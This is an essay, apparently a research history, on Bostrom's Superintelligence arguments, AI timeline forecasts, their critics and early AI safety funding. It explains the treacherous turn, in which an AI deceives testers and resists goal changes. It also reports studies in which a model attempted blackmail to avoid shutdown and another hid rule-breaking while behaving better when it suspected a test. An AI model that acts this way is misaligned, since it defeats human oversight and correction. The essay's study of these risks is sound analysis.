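Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The thesis is Bostrom's answer to the many people who would expect a very intelligent machine to realise that harming people is wrong. Such a machine could know exactly what people consider wrong and have no motive to avoid it.

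This shows only that a clever machine with a bad goal is possible. To explain why such a goal would be dangerous, Bostrom proposed the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. In his best-known example, a machine that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. In another, a machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture in mathematics, turns the solar system into a computer, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

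As Open Philanthropy stressed, the danger in these stories is that the machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and they gave it the wrong one. The machine does not hate people or misunderstand them. An upper limit on the goal might not help. A machine told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check.

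Bostrom's idea of the *treacherous turn* is that the tests programmers run before trusting a machine could mislead them. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he imagines decades in which better AI means fewer accidents, such as driverless car crashes, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a team builds a more general system and tests it in isolation, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them once they can no longer stop it.

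The machine need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

Suppose the programmers think there is a 10% chance that their machine has a dangerous goal. If half of all dangerous machines would fail the tests and every safe one would pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If every dangerous machine would also pass, because it can tell it is being tested, the chance stays at 10%. The weak point in Bostrom's story is that the machine has to become good at deception before anyone catches it trying. Clumsy attempts by weaker machines might warn people.

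Bostrom calls the task of preventing all this the *control problem*. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or building an "oracle" that only answers questions. But an oracle can still influence whoever reads its answers, and a machine that could influence nothing would be useless. The other is to give the machine good goals, but anyone writing them down has to anticipate every bad way of satisfying them. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong said that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Programmers could instead have the machine learn what people value, but Brundage judged that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough to build soon.

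The order matters because of instrumental convergence. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, so its makers might have only one chance to get it right.

### What the book does with computing power

Early in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy's doubling time fell from 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers to 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another change of that size would reduce it to about two weeks. Bostrom declines to rely on this pattern, writing that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He is referring to curves of economic growth, but the book also treats computing power quite differently from his 1998 paper, which used Moore's law to calculate when computers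 would match the brain.

The longest hardware calculation in the book is about rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already published it. They estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate all the animal brains that evolution had to work with:

- About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵.
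- The simulation has to cover a billion years of evolution and finish within one year.
- A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed take up to 10,000 times more than that. More abstract models might need a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simple one.

Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year, with 10²⁵ neurons at a time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because even one operation per second for each neuron would require 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 did 3.4 × 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, supercomputers would take 117 years to reach 10³⁴ and 184 years to reach 10⁴⁴. Bostrom concluded that even another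 century of Moore's law would not be enough.

He then explained why the estimate could not be used as a forecast. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and a programmer looking for it could search much more efficiently. This might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. With the largest reduction and the lowest requirement, an ordinary computer could already run the search in 2014, while the smallest reduction and the highest requirement would still mean waiting about 150 years.

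The estimate could also be far too low. Intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if this happened very rarely. If intelligent life appears on only one in 10³⁰ planets that have simple life, programmers might have to rerun evolution 10³⁰ times. Bostrom therefore thought evolution was of little use for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

A commenter in Grace's reading group suggested that training a neural network could be a shortcut, because researchers can calculate how to adjust all its connections at once, whereas evolution has to try random changes. The commenter thought this alone could make the search ten billion times faster. Deep learning later succeeded through this kind of training.

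Besides computing power, brain emulation requires detailed scans and a way to turn them into a working model. Bostrom used the roadmap he had written with Sandberg to suggest that all three might be ready around the middle of the century, with a large margin of error. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why hardware is not enough. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists had mapped their connections by the mid-1980s, but nobody had emulated it by 2014 because the map did not show how strong the connections were.

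Bostrom was more interested in which requirement for brain emulation would be met last. If it was computing power, people would get a warning, because they would emulate a bee's brain and then a mouse's before they had enough power to emulate a human's. If it was a good model of the neuron, a simulation that had never worked might suddenly start working at full human scale.

The remaining argument that uses computing power concerns a hardware overhang, in which the software for human-level AI arrives after the hardware to run it has become cheap. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that people could then copy the AI until AIs outnumbered people, and that some copies might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive. An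 overhang affects how dangerous the arrival of human-level AI would be, but it is not a forecast of when that will happen.

Kurzweil mostly welcomed faster computers, but Bostrom argued that they were probably undesirable because they would bring AI sooner, leave less time to prepare, and let people build it by brute force without understanding it well. Grace's *Superintelligence 27* notes Bostrom's view that existing hardware was good enough for many of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate.

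Bostrom was cautious about dates. He noted that forecasters had been putting human-level AI about 20 years away ever since the 1940s, which is close enough to get attention but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. He also cited a survey of AI researchers, but thought they gave too little probability to late dates, including dates after 2100. He concluded that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. When he did extend a trend, his estimate was too late. Go programs were improving by about one rank a year, so he thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

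A way to see how much of the argument needs faster hardware is to imagine that computers had stopped improving in 2014:

| Claim | If computers had stopped improving in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Machines could be much more intelligent than people | Still plausible, because of the physical advantages of electronics |
| Programmers could build a superintelligent AI | Possible only if existing computers were enough for the right program |
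| People could emulate a human brain | Very unlikely |
| Takeoff could be fast | Less likely, though existing computers could still run many copies of an efficient AI |
| A machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous and hard to control | Unchanged |
| It could happen this century | Much less likely |

Bostrom thought someone could probably, in principle, write an AI capable of improving itself "on an ordinary present-day personal computer", but he considered it unlikely that anyone would soon have the necessary insight.

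Much of the urgency of Bostrom's warning depends on extrapolating hardware progress, though the warning itself does not. Even the urgency requires only the broad assumption that computers will keep improving for some decades, without an estimate of the brain's computing power or the year when $1,000 will buy it.

### How the book reached donors and the public

The book's influence spread quickly. In early August 2014, Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The *Financial Times* and *The Economist* reviewed it favourably. That October, 80,000 Hours told the book's readers that the field needed researchers, project managers and funding, and offered to introduce them to the right organisations. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million went towards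 a centre led by Bostrom. Bill Gates also recommended the book. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* introduced the magazine's readers to Bostrom's ideas and to Good's passage about ultraintelligent machines.

Many more people probably came across the argument through Tim Urban, who published two long illustrated essays about AI on the blog *Wait But Why* in January 2015. In the first, Urban relies heavily on Kurzweil. He explains Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, uses Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and says that an affordable computer should match this by 2025. In the second, he contrasts Kurzweil's hopes for superintelligence with Bostrom's fears.

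Urban's essays combined two arguments that Bostrom had kept mostly separate. They used Kurzweil's curves to argue that superintelligence was coming soon, and drew on Bostrom to argue that it might kill everyone. This may be one reason people like Todd remember the early case as a Kurzweil-style argument, even though its most influential book, Superintelligence, did not make that argument.

Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, recommended both Bostrom's book and Urban's posts in August 2015. It called the book the most detailed argument for one particular danger from AI, but did not endorse all of Bostrom's arguments. It suggested Urban's posts to people who wanted something shorter, again noting that it did not necessarily agree with everything in them. It also pointed readers to critics of the book in an online discussion hosted by Edge.

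### The critics and the replies to them

Open Philanthropy found most of the critics on Edge unconvincing. Some discussed conscious machines with negative emotions, but Bostrom was worried about a machine that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal. Brundage made the same complaint about newspaper articles that pointed to the limits of existing AI. Bostrom had accepted that superintelligence might be decades away, and argued that the problem was hard enough to justify starting early.

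Hanson had a better objection, which Brundage quotes. He thought intelligence was just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". In his view, innovation comes from many people in many places, and one project could not suddenly outpace everyone else. Bostrom could reply that a general method of learning would improve many abilities together. Deep learning supports this reply, since the same basic method improved vision, speech and game-playing. But by 2026 no company had used that method to gain anything like a decisive lead over all its rivals, which supports Hanson.

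The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought progress might stall because some problems get exponentially harder. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance might rise steeply, as in the bottom row of the takeoff table, or even more steeply. Bengio presented this only as a possibility, so it was a reason to be less confident in a fast takeoff but not to rule one out. He later became one of the most prominent scientists warning about the risks of AI.

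*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that people dominate the Earth because their brains are slightly better than those of other apes. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. For example, elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

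Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely that the benefits of greater intelligence would be so limited. Human ancestors became much more powerful after a change that was brief by evolutionary standards, and a superintelligent machine could use all the technology people had already built. But Davis was right that intelligence does not automatically bring power. Anyone who thinks a machine could take over the world has to explain how, and Bostrom's scenarios are necessarily speculative.

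In his post *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence disputed the idea of an intellect that is better than people at everything. People think much faster than they can speak, so most of their conclusions stay in their heads, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. If emotional intelligence comes from having to guess what others are thinking, a machine might never acquire it in the same form. But a machine could be dangerous without sharing human feelings if it predicted people well enough.

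Open Philanthropy had its own doubts. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of a good tournament player to beating every human, so AI in general might also pass through the human range slowly. Narrow scientific systems could change the world before anyone had a machine with broad goals. A machine might also set its own score to the maximum and do nothing worse. Open Philanthropy thought this uncertainty was a reason to prepare because so much was at stake.

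Brundage accepted that an intelligence explosion was worth serious research, but thought the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether one would happen. He also found its policy advice thin. Bostrom wanted society to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but gave little guidance on how to do this or which technologies he meant. A donor persuaded by the book would still have had to look elsewhere for something to fund. The best defence of the book is that Bostrom was trying to establish that the problem existed.

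The most thorough criticism from within effective altruism came in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, argued that the classic arguments relied too heavily on a sudden jump to very powerful AI. If AI improves gradually, people will probably meet milder versions of the same problems first and have time to fix them.

Garfinkel also thought the arguments moved too easily from what is possible to what is likely. The orthogonality thesis shows that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, but engineers do not choose machines at random from all possible ones. Most ways of assembling an aeroplane's parts produce something that cannot fly, yet engineers design and test until they find one that works safely. AI developers likewise shape a system's behaviour as they make it more capable. Garfinkel still favoured more effort on AI safety,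 but thought these arguments gave a weaker reason for it than many people supposed.

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that an AI system, unlike an aeroplane, might behave differently when engineers are testing it. Training rewards good behaviour, and the system might behave well for the wrong reasons. Gradual progress also helps only if developers notice early problems and take the time to fix them properly, which is harder when they are racing one another.

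Researchers have since seen some of the behaviours Bostrom predicted in artificial tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. One model, Claude Opus 4, found out that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. This resembles Bostrom's subgoal of self-preservation, although the researchers had deliberately left the model few other options.

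*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or withheld information about 13% of the time in tests, and that extra training cut this to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to remark that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, which is the difficulty Bostrom had described.

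## How far did the case rest on computing trends?

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd says that Bostrom and others at first reasoned from the growth of computing power to human-level AI within a couple of decades, or perhaps 50 years. He says he wrote a "small call to arms" around 2016 because several things had happened close together: AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, deep learning was working so well that he expected more breakthroughs, and OpenAI had started.

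### What 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2016

The call to arms Todd describes is almost certainly 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, from January 2016. The October 2014 appeal fits the description less well because it came out before OpenAI existed.

80,000 Hours opened with forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser was 70% confident that it would arrive in 10 to 120 years. In a survey, some of the most-cited AI researchers estimated how soon there would be a 10% chance of it having arrived. Their median estimate was about ten years and their mean was 20. 80,000 Hours compared this to hearing that there was a 10% chance of aliens landing on Earth within 20 years.

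The rest was mostly about money. Google had bought DeepMind, for $400 million by this account, and investors had then funded other companies trying to build human-level AI. Donors had given tens of millions of dollars to safety research. The month before, OpenAI's founders had announced a billion-dollar project and promised to share its results freely, which 80,000 Hours thought would probably bring human-level AI sooner.

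The piece contains nothing about computing trends, the brain's computing power, deep learning or AlphaGo, whose match with Lee Sedol was still two months away. Todd is right about OpenAI but places AlphaGo a few weeks too early. The mistake is easy to make ten years later, but it makes the appeal sound more technical than it was. 80,000 Hours argued that experts could not rule out human-level AI soon, and that a lot of money was now going into building it.

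Investment is weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, because investors can be wrong and can profit from AI that does only one job. It is a better reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will keep progressing as slowly as it did in earlier decades. Muehlhauser quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that several uses of AI had recently become good enough to sell, so even small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more research money. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

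80,000 Hours inferred from Muehlhauser's 70% interval of 10–120 years that he saw a significant chance of human-level AI within 20 years. That is a fair reading, but the interval does not show how large the chance was. Most of the remaining 30% must lie beyond 120 years, because Muehlhauser also "confidently" predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten. If the 70% is spread evenly over the 110 years, only about 6% falls between years 10 and 20. If it is spread evenly across doublings of the wait (10 to 20 years, 20 to 40, and so on), about 20% does.

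### Two versions of Muehlhauser's report

The appeal could still have depended on computing trends indirectly, through the report behind that interval. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, drew mainly on surveys of experts and extrapolations of hardware trends. He published it in October 2015 and substantially rewrote the part about trends in April 2016. The two versions differ on how useful hardware extrapolation is:

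| | October 2015 | After April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on hardware extrapolation | Lists four weaknesses but gives no overall weight | "very little weight"; "very limited usefulness" |
| When brain-equivalent hardware becomes affordable | Between a few years earlier and about 2055, for $1 million | Separate examples, from already affordable to 2087 |
| Most important weakness | None singled out | Operations per second leave out better algorithms and better chip designs |
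| Agreement with expert opinion | "interesting" | "a bit interesting" |
| 70% interval for human-level AI | 10–120 years | 10–120 years |

In the first version, Muehlhauser (2015) introduced trend extrapolation quite favourably. A review of past technology forecasts had suggested that extending measured trends usually gives more accurate results than asking experts. His range for the hardware ended in 2044 because he counted only Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer dates for emulating a brain. Including their dates for ordinary computers would have extended it to 2087.

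The four weaknesses appear in both versions: nobody knew how much computing the brain does, the brain works differently from a computer, good algorithms can make up for slow hardware, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. The first is hard to fix. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* gives a deliberately far-fetched example in which some neurons fire only to keep themselves ready for use, and nobody knows to leave them out when estimating how much computing the brain does.

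In the rewritten version, Muehlhauser added that hardware and software are hard to separate. Researchers often credited deep learning's success to the way its algorithms suited graphics chips, so it was unclear how much of that success was due to the hardware. Engineers could also design chips for a particular task, which made the two even harder to separate.

The phrase "very little weight" therefore dates from the month before Open Philanthropy announced its new priority, and 80,000 Hours could not have read it in January. It is poor evidence of what effective altruists thought about computing trends in 2014 or 2015. But mostly the emphasis had changed. Muehlhauser had already made the main objections in October without changing the conclusion that surveys and hardware trends suggested, "but only weakly", that human-level AI would probably arrive in the twenty-first century. His interval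 stayed the same too. He may not have reconsidered it, but more likely it had never depended much on the hardware dates.

Muehlhauser's interval was largely a matter of judgement. He got his lower limit partly by thinking about what AI could not yet do. For example, the most general system in 2015 could not beat every Atari game, so someone might guess that AI needed at least 15 more years to match people at every PlayStation 3 game. He admitted that he had never seen anyone make this kind of guess with much more than gut feeling. He thought that if he forgot his answer and someone asked him again, he might just as easily say 15–90 years or 10–150.

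The definition of human-level AI could also change the forecast date by a decade or more. Muehlhauser suggested defining it as a machine that could learn 95% of occupations, each within six months, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as a human worker. If prices fall tenfold every four years, as Grace assumed, a machine at that cost limit becomes possible 16 years before one that costs the same as a worker. Most forecasters did not specify a cost.

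### What the most-cited researchers expected

Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours used the same survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. They called human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence" because existing terms, such as "singularity", would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions.

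The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
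| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Muehlhauser thought only the most-cited researchers were a useful sample. In most other surveys, the respondents were enthusiasts for human-level AI, happened to attend a particular event, or were mostly not AI scientists. But the most-cited group had only 29 people, and they disagreed widely. Their mean dates were 2034, 2072 and 2168, much later than the medians, because some gave very late years.

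The published averages also leave out people who ticked "never". Across all four groups, seven people did so for the 50% date and 28, about a sixth of all respondents, for the 90% date. Counting those 28 answers as later than any date would make the 90% median later.

A bigger worry is that 71 of the most-cited researchers did not answer. People who think human-level AI is a silly idea have little reason to complete a survey about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused and told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether the non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of them to reply. Only two did, and both gave earlier dates than the group's average. That is slightly reassuring, but the views of the other 15 remain unknown.

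The survey is better evidence that many experts thought human-level AI was possible this century than that it would arrive by any particular date. The most-cited researchers also took the danger fairly seriously. They gave an average 8% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if it ever existed, would have an extremely bad long-run effect, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

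### Did the experts get their dates from Kurzweil?

The surveys and the hardware extrapolations both pointed to roughly the middle of the century, but the two methods may not have been independent. Muehlhauser suspected that many of the experts surveyed already knew Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, which may have strongly influenced their answers. If so, the agreement does less to support either method.

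Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Suppose also that Kurzweil's forecast and the expert survey are each twice as likely to point to such a date if human-level AI will arrive by then as if it won't. If the two are independent, their agreement raises the probability to 80%. If the experts copied Kurzweil, the survey adds no evidence and the probability rises only to 67%.

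Muehlhauser called this his impression and did not offer evidence for it. Müller and Bostrom's results give it little support. Before asking about dates, they asked people to choose, from 17 options, any number of approaches that would contribute most to human-level AI. "Faster computing hardware" came fifth, chosen by 37.3% of respondents, behind cognitive science, neural networks and two others. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If hardware extrapolations had strongly shaped the dates, people who chose hardware might have given different dates from everyone else. But this is a weak test, because someone could have answered with Kurzweil's date in mind without thinking that hardware mattered most.

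Older polls also suggest that experts could arrive at such dates without Kurzweil. In 1972, before Moravec or Kurzweil had published a forecast, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and they were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer. In 2013 the most-cited researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 37 years away, within the same range.

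In 2006, a year after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out, participants at a Dartmouth College conference voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said it would never happen. The question set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, but the result shows that many people in the field could know about Kurzweil's curves and still be unconvinced.

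So direct copying was probably not the main reason for the agreement. Muehlhauser also raised another possible explanation, that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may guess 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems impossible and anything later seems overconfident. On Grace's chart of past forecasts, the median date appeared to get about a year later every year. If experts were guessing like this, the survey contained very little information about AI, and it agreed with the hardware dates partly by coincidence.

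His worry about shared sources applies more clearly to forecasts that individuals had published. In May 2016 Muehlhauser added that about 70% of the forecasts on the chart came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the people on the chart had been talking to one another, so it showed fewer independent opinions than it appeared to.

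### Karnofsky's 10%

Open Philanthropy needed to estimate the probability of transformative AI more than its arrival date. In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support one of at least 1%.

Karnofsky discussed surveys and hardware trends first because he thought readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, then explained that he relied much more on other things. The survey answers seemed to him mostly off the cuff. Their dates might be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or too late if researchers were extrapolating from decades when the field had far less money and far fewer people. He also mentioned the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation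 on Mars and thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky had not found a systematic argument for such a long wait.

Karnofsky's own argument started from recent progress in deep learning. He was impressed that one method had worked on so many different tasks. Many people he spoke to assumed that AI would need a separate insight for almost everything people do. A machine scientist, for example, might need one kind of algorithm to read papers and a completely different one to decide which questions were worth asking. Others thought a few general methods might be enough. Karnofsky thought most past progress in AI fit the first view better, but that deep learning had provided some evidence for the second. If the second view was right, transformative AI might require only one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning.

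Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt then worked with three other early-career researchers on a document listing the "core open problems" in AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not seem especially long, and some of the problems might share a solution. None clearly needed decades of trial and error or new discoveries about the brain, though some might be very hard. Taken together, the researchers' estimates pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

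Karnofsky compared this with growing meat from stem cells, where scientists could already name several difficult steps, some requiring slow experiments and regulatory approval. He gave that technology at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he did not give every exciting technology a 10% chance.

The weakness of the argument is that nobody outside the group could check it, because the researchers had not published their list. Such a list will also miss obstacles that nobody has met yet. Karnofsky accepted that there might be many of these, and did not expect his post to convince people who had not taken part in the conversations. He also wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%, but a reader who had seen only the post would have had none for a figure above 10% either.

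Another reason for doubt was that AI researchers had been far too optimistic between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s. Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But he thought researchers had been fairly cautious since then, so one period of over-optimism was not a strong reason to dismiss a probability as modest as 10%.

He also said he would have lowered his estimate if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower guesses. Hardware was a secondary consideration, but he would have thought quite differently if computers had clearly still been several decades from matching the brain's estimated power. Muehlhauser's review suggested that they might already have matched it.

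Karnofsky therefore used hardware extrapolation to check that nothing ruled out transformative AI soon. This is a much less demanding use than Kurzweil's. Whether the hardware date is 2009 or 2027 matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but either was early enough for Karnofsky's purpose. Only the most detailed brain simulations, which might not be affordable until 2055 or later, would have failed the check.

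### Where the Kurzweil-style argument did appear

Todd's description fits the movement's earlier thinkers well in the late 1990s. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* covers 21 forecasts and arguments from 1970 to 2015, and at least 13 of them rely partly or mainly on computing power. One of the 13 is by Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI four years later. In 1996 he calculated that a singularity would occur in 2021, by extending the hardware trend and assuming that faster computers would help to design their successors.

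Two more papers are by Bostrom: the 1998 paper with its high and low estimates of the brain's processing power, and *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000). *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argues that the possibility of human-level AI before 2050 should be taken seriously. Bostrom was fairly confident that computers would match the brain's processing power in the foreseeable future. IBM was planning a supercomputer called Blue Gene for about 2005 that would do more than a billion MIPS, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain. Bostrom also thought AI had disappointed people for so long because researchers had been trying to produce human intelligence with less processing power than a cockroach has.

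Muehlhauser and Bostrom had both changed their approach before effective altruists put much money into AI. In a 2013 analysis on the AI Impacts list, Muehlhauser argued that hardware trends were not enough on their own, because AI also depended on software, which might improve in sudden jumps. In his 2014 book, Bostrom used surveys and interviews to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. Todd, who talked to Bostrom in Oxford around 2010, may have heard both the older argument and the newer one.

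Popular writing in 2015 returned to Kurzweil's ideas. Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, applied Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to technology in general as well as to computers. In the text that Gizmodo Australia republished, his example is the film *Back to the Future*, whose hero travels from 1985 to 1955 and finds a strange world. Urban thought a teenager sent from 2015 to 1985 would be even more lost, without the internet or a mobile phone, because technology had changed faster between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous 30 years. The example explains the idea well, but it relies on an impression of how strange the past would feel and does not measure how fast technology improves.

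Effective altruists recommended Urban's essays. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Ryan noted that the first had 22,000 shares on social media and predicted that the series would be "the go-to popular introduction to AI risk" for several years. Guan (2015), in a Future of Life Institute post titled *Wait But Why*, called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". 80,000 Hours linked to it in the January 2016 appeal, next to Bostrom's book. The appeal never mentions computing power, but readers could learn Kurzweil's argument by following that link.

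Open Philanthropy also recommended Urban, but its staff gave other reasons for funding work on AI risk. So the Kurzweil-style argument was important in introducing people to AI risk, but much less important in the largest funder's justification for its spending.

### Taking the hardware argument away

Suppose nobody had ever compared a computer with a brain. An effective altruist in 2016 would still have had at least three reasons to think AI might arrive soon enough to matter:

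| Evidence | Chance within 20 years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The most-cited researchers' answers | 12–28% for human-level AI | Only 29 people replied, perhaps with guesses |
| The judgement of Karnofsky and his advisers | At least 10% for transformative AI | Outsiders could not check the reasoning |
| The age of the field | About 25% for a clear sign that human-level AI is near | Uses almost no information about AI |

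The survey's range comes from assuming that the probability rises steadily between the 10% and 50% dates. This gives a probability of 28% by 2036 using the median dates and 12% using the mean dates.

The last row uses an idea from Fallenstein and Mennen, whose 2013 analysis is also on the AI Impacts list. They treated the wait as a problem of pure ignorance. In the simplest version of such a model, if researchers have worked for 60 years without success, the chance that they will need at least t more years is:

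**60 ÷ (60 + t)**

The formula gives a 50% chance that AI takes at least another 60 years and a 25% chance that it arrives within 20. It would give the same odds for any problem that had gone unsolved for 60 years, including an impossible one, so it deserves little weight on its own. But it does show that someone who knew nothing about computing trends would not have to conclude that AI was centuries away.

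None of this evidence is strong, but the case for working on AI risk did not require it to be. Even Karnofsky's more cautious figure, a 1% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, would mean 3.7 million expected deaths if combined with the 5% chance of a fatal accident used earlier as an illustration. Todd similarly told The Cognitive Revolution that AI would be "a huge deal" even if it took 50 years.

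The expected date of transformative AI mattered more to how high AI risk should rank. Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of its arriving within 20 years had been below 10%, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority. If it was 50 years away, later researchers would know much more about the machines they were trying to make safe, and early money would probably achieve less.

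The case depended more on computers continuing to improve than on any comparison with the brain. Karnofsky called past decades' hardware improvements a key factor in making deep learning practical, so anyone who expected its rapid progress to continue was partly relying on more computing power. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2016, the 10% estimate would have been harder to defend, although laboratories could still have found better algorithms or bought more chips. Spending a thousand times as much on chips would have had about the same effect as ten doublings in price-performance.

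The reasons people gave in writing may also differ from the ones that first persuaded them. Muehlhauser noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of a forecast, such as the lesson of past failures, the person rarely changed their predicted date for human-level AI. He suspected that people hadn't arrived at their dates through the reasons they stated, and that he might not have either. Someone who came to expect human-level AI by mid-century after reading Kurzweil in 2005 could have kept that date in 2016 but cited surveys and deep learning to support it.

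## How neglected was the problem?

80,000 Hours ranked AI above global health mostly because AI scored higher on neglectedness. That should have been the easiest of the three scores to check, since money and people can be counted. Yet 80,000 Hours' own figures seem to conflict. In January 2016 it wrote that the field had raised several tens of millions of dollars in the previous year or two, and in April it put total funding at "well under $10 million a year".

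### Counting the money

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five organisations working on risks from AI and found financial figures for only two. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's institute had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and a Stanford project called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have figures.

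The volunteer-run Future of Life Institute was also giving out Musk's $10 million as research grants, along with some money from Open Philanthropy. In 2015 it received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million.

Sebastian Farquhar later made a more careful count. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where only part of an organisation's work was about AI, as at Bostrom's institute, Farquhar estimated the share:

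| Year | Spending on AI safety | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all at MIRI and Bostrom's institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grew, and a few company researchers started work |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Researchers began spending the Future of Life Institute's grants, and DeepMind hired |
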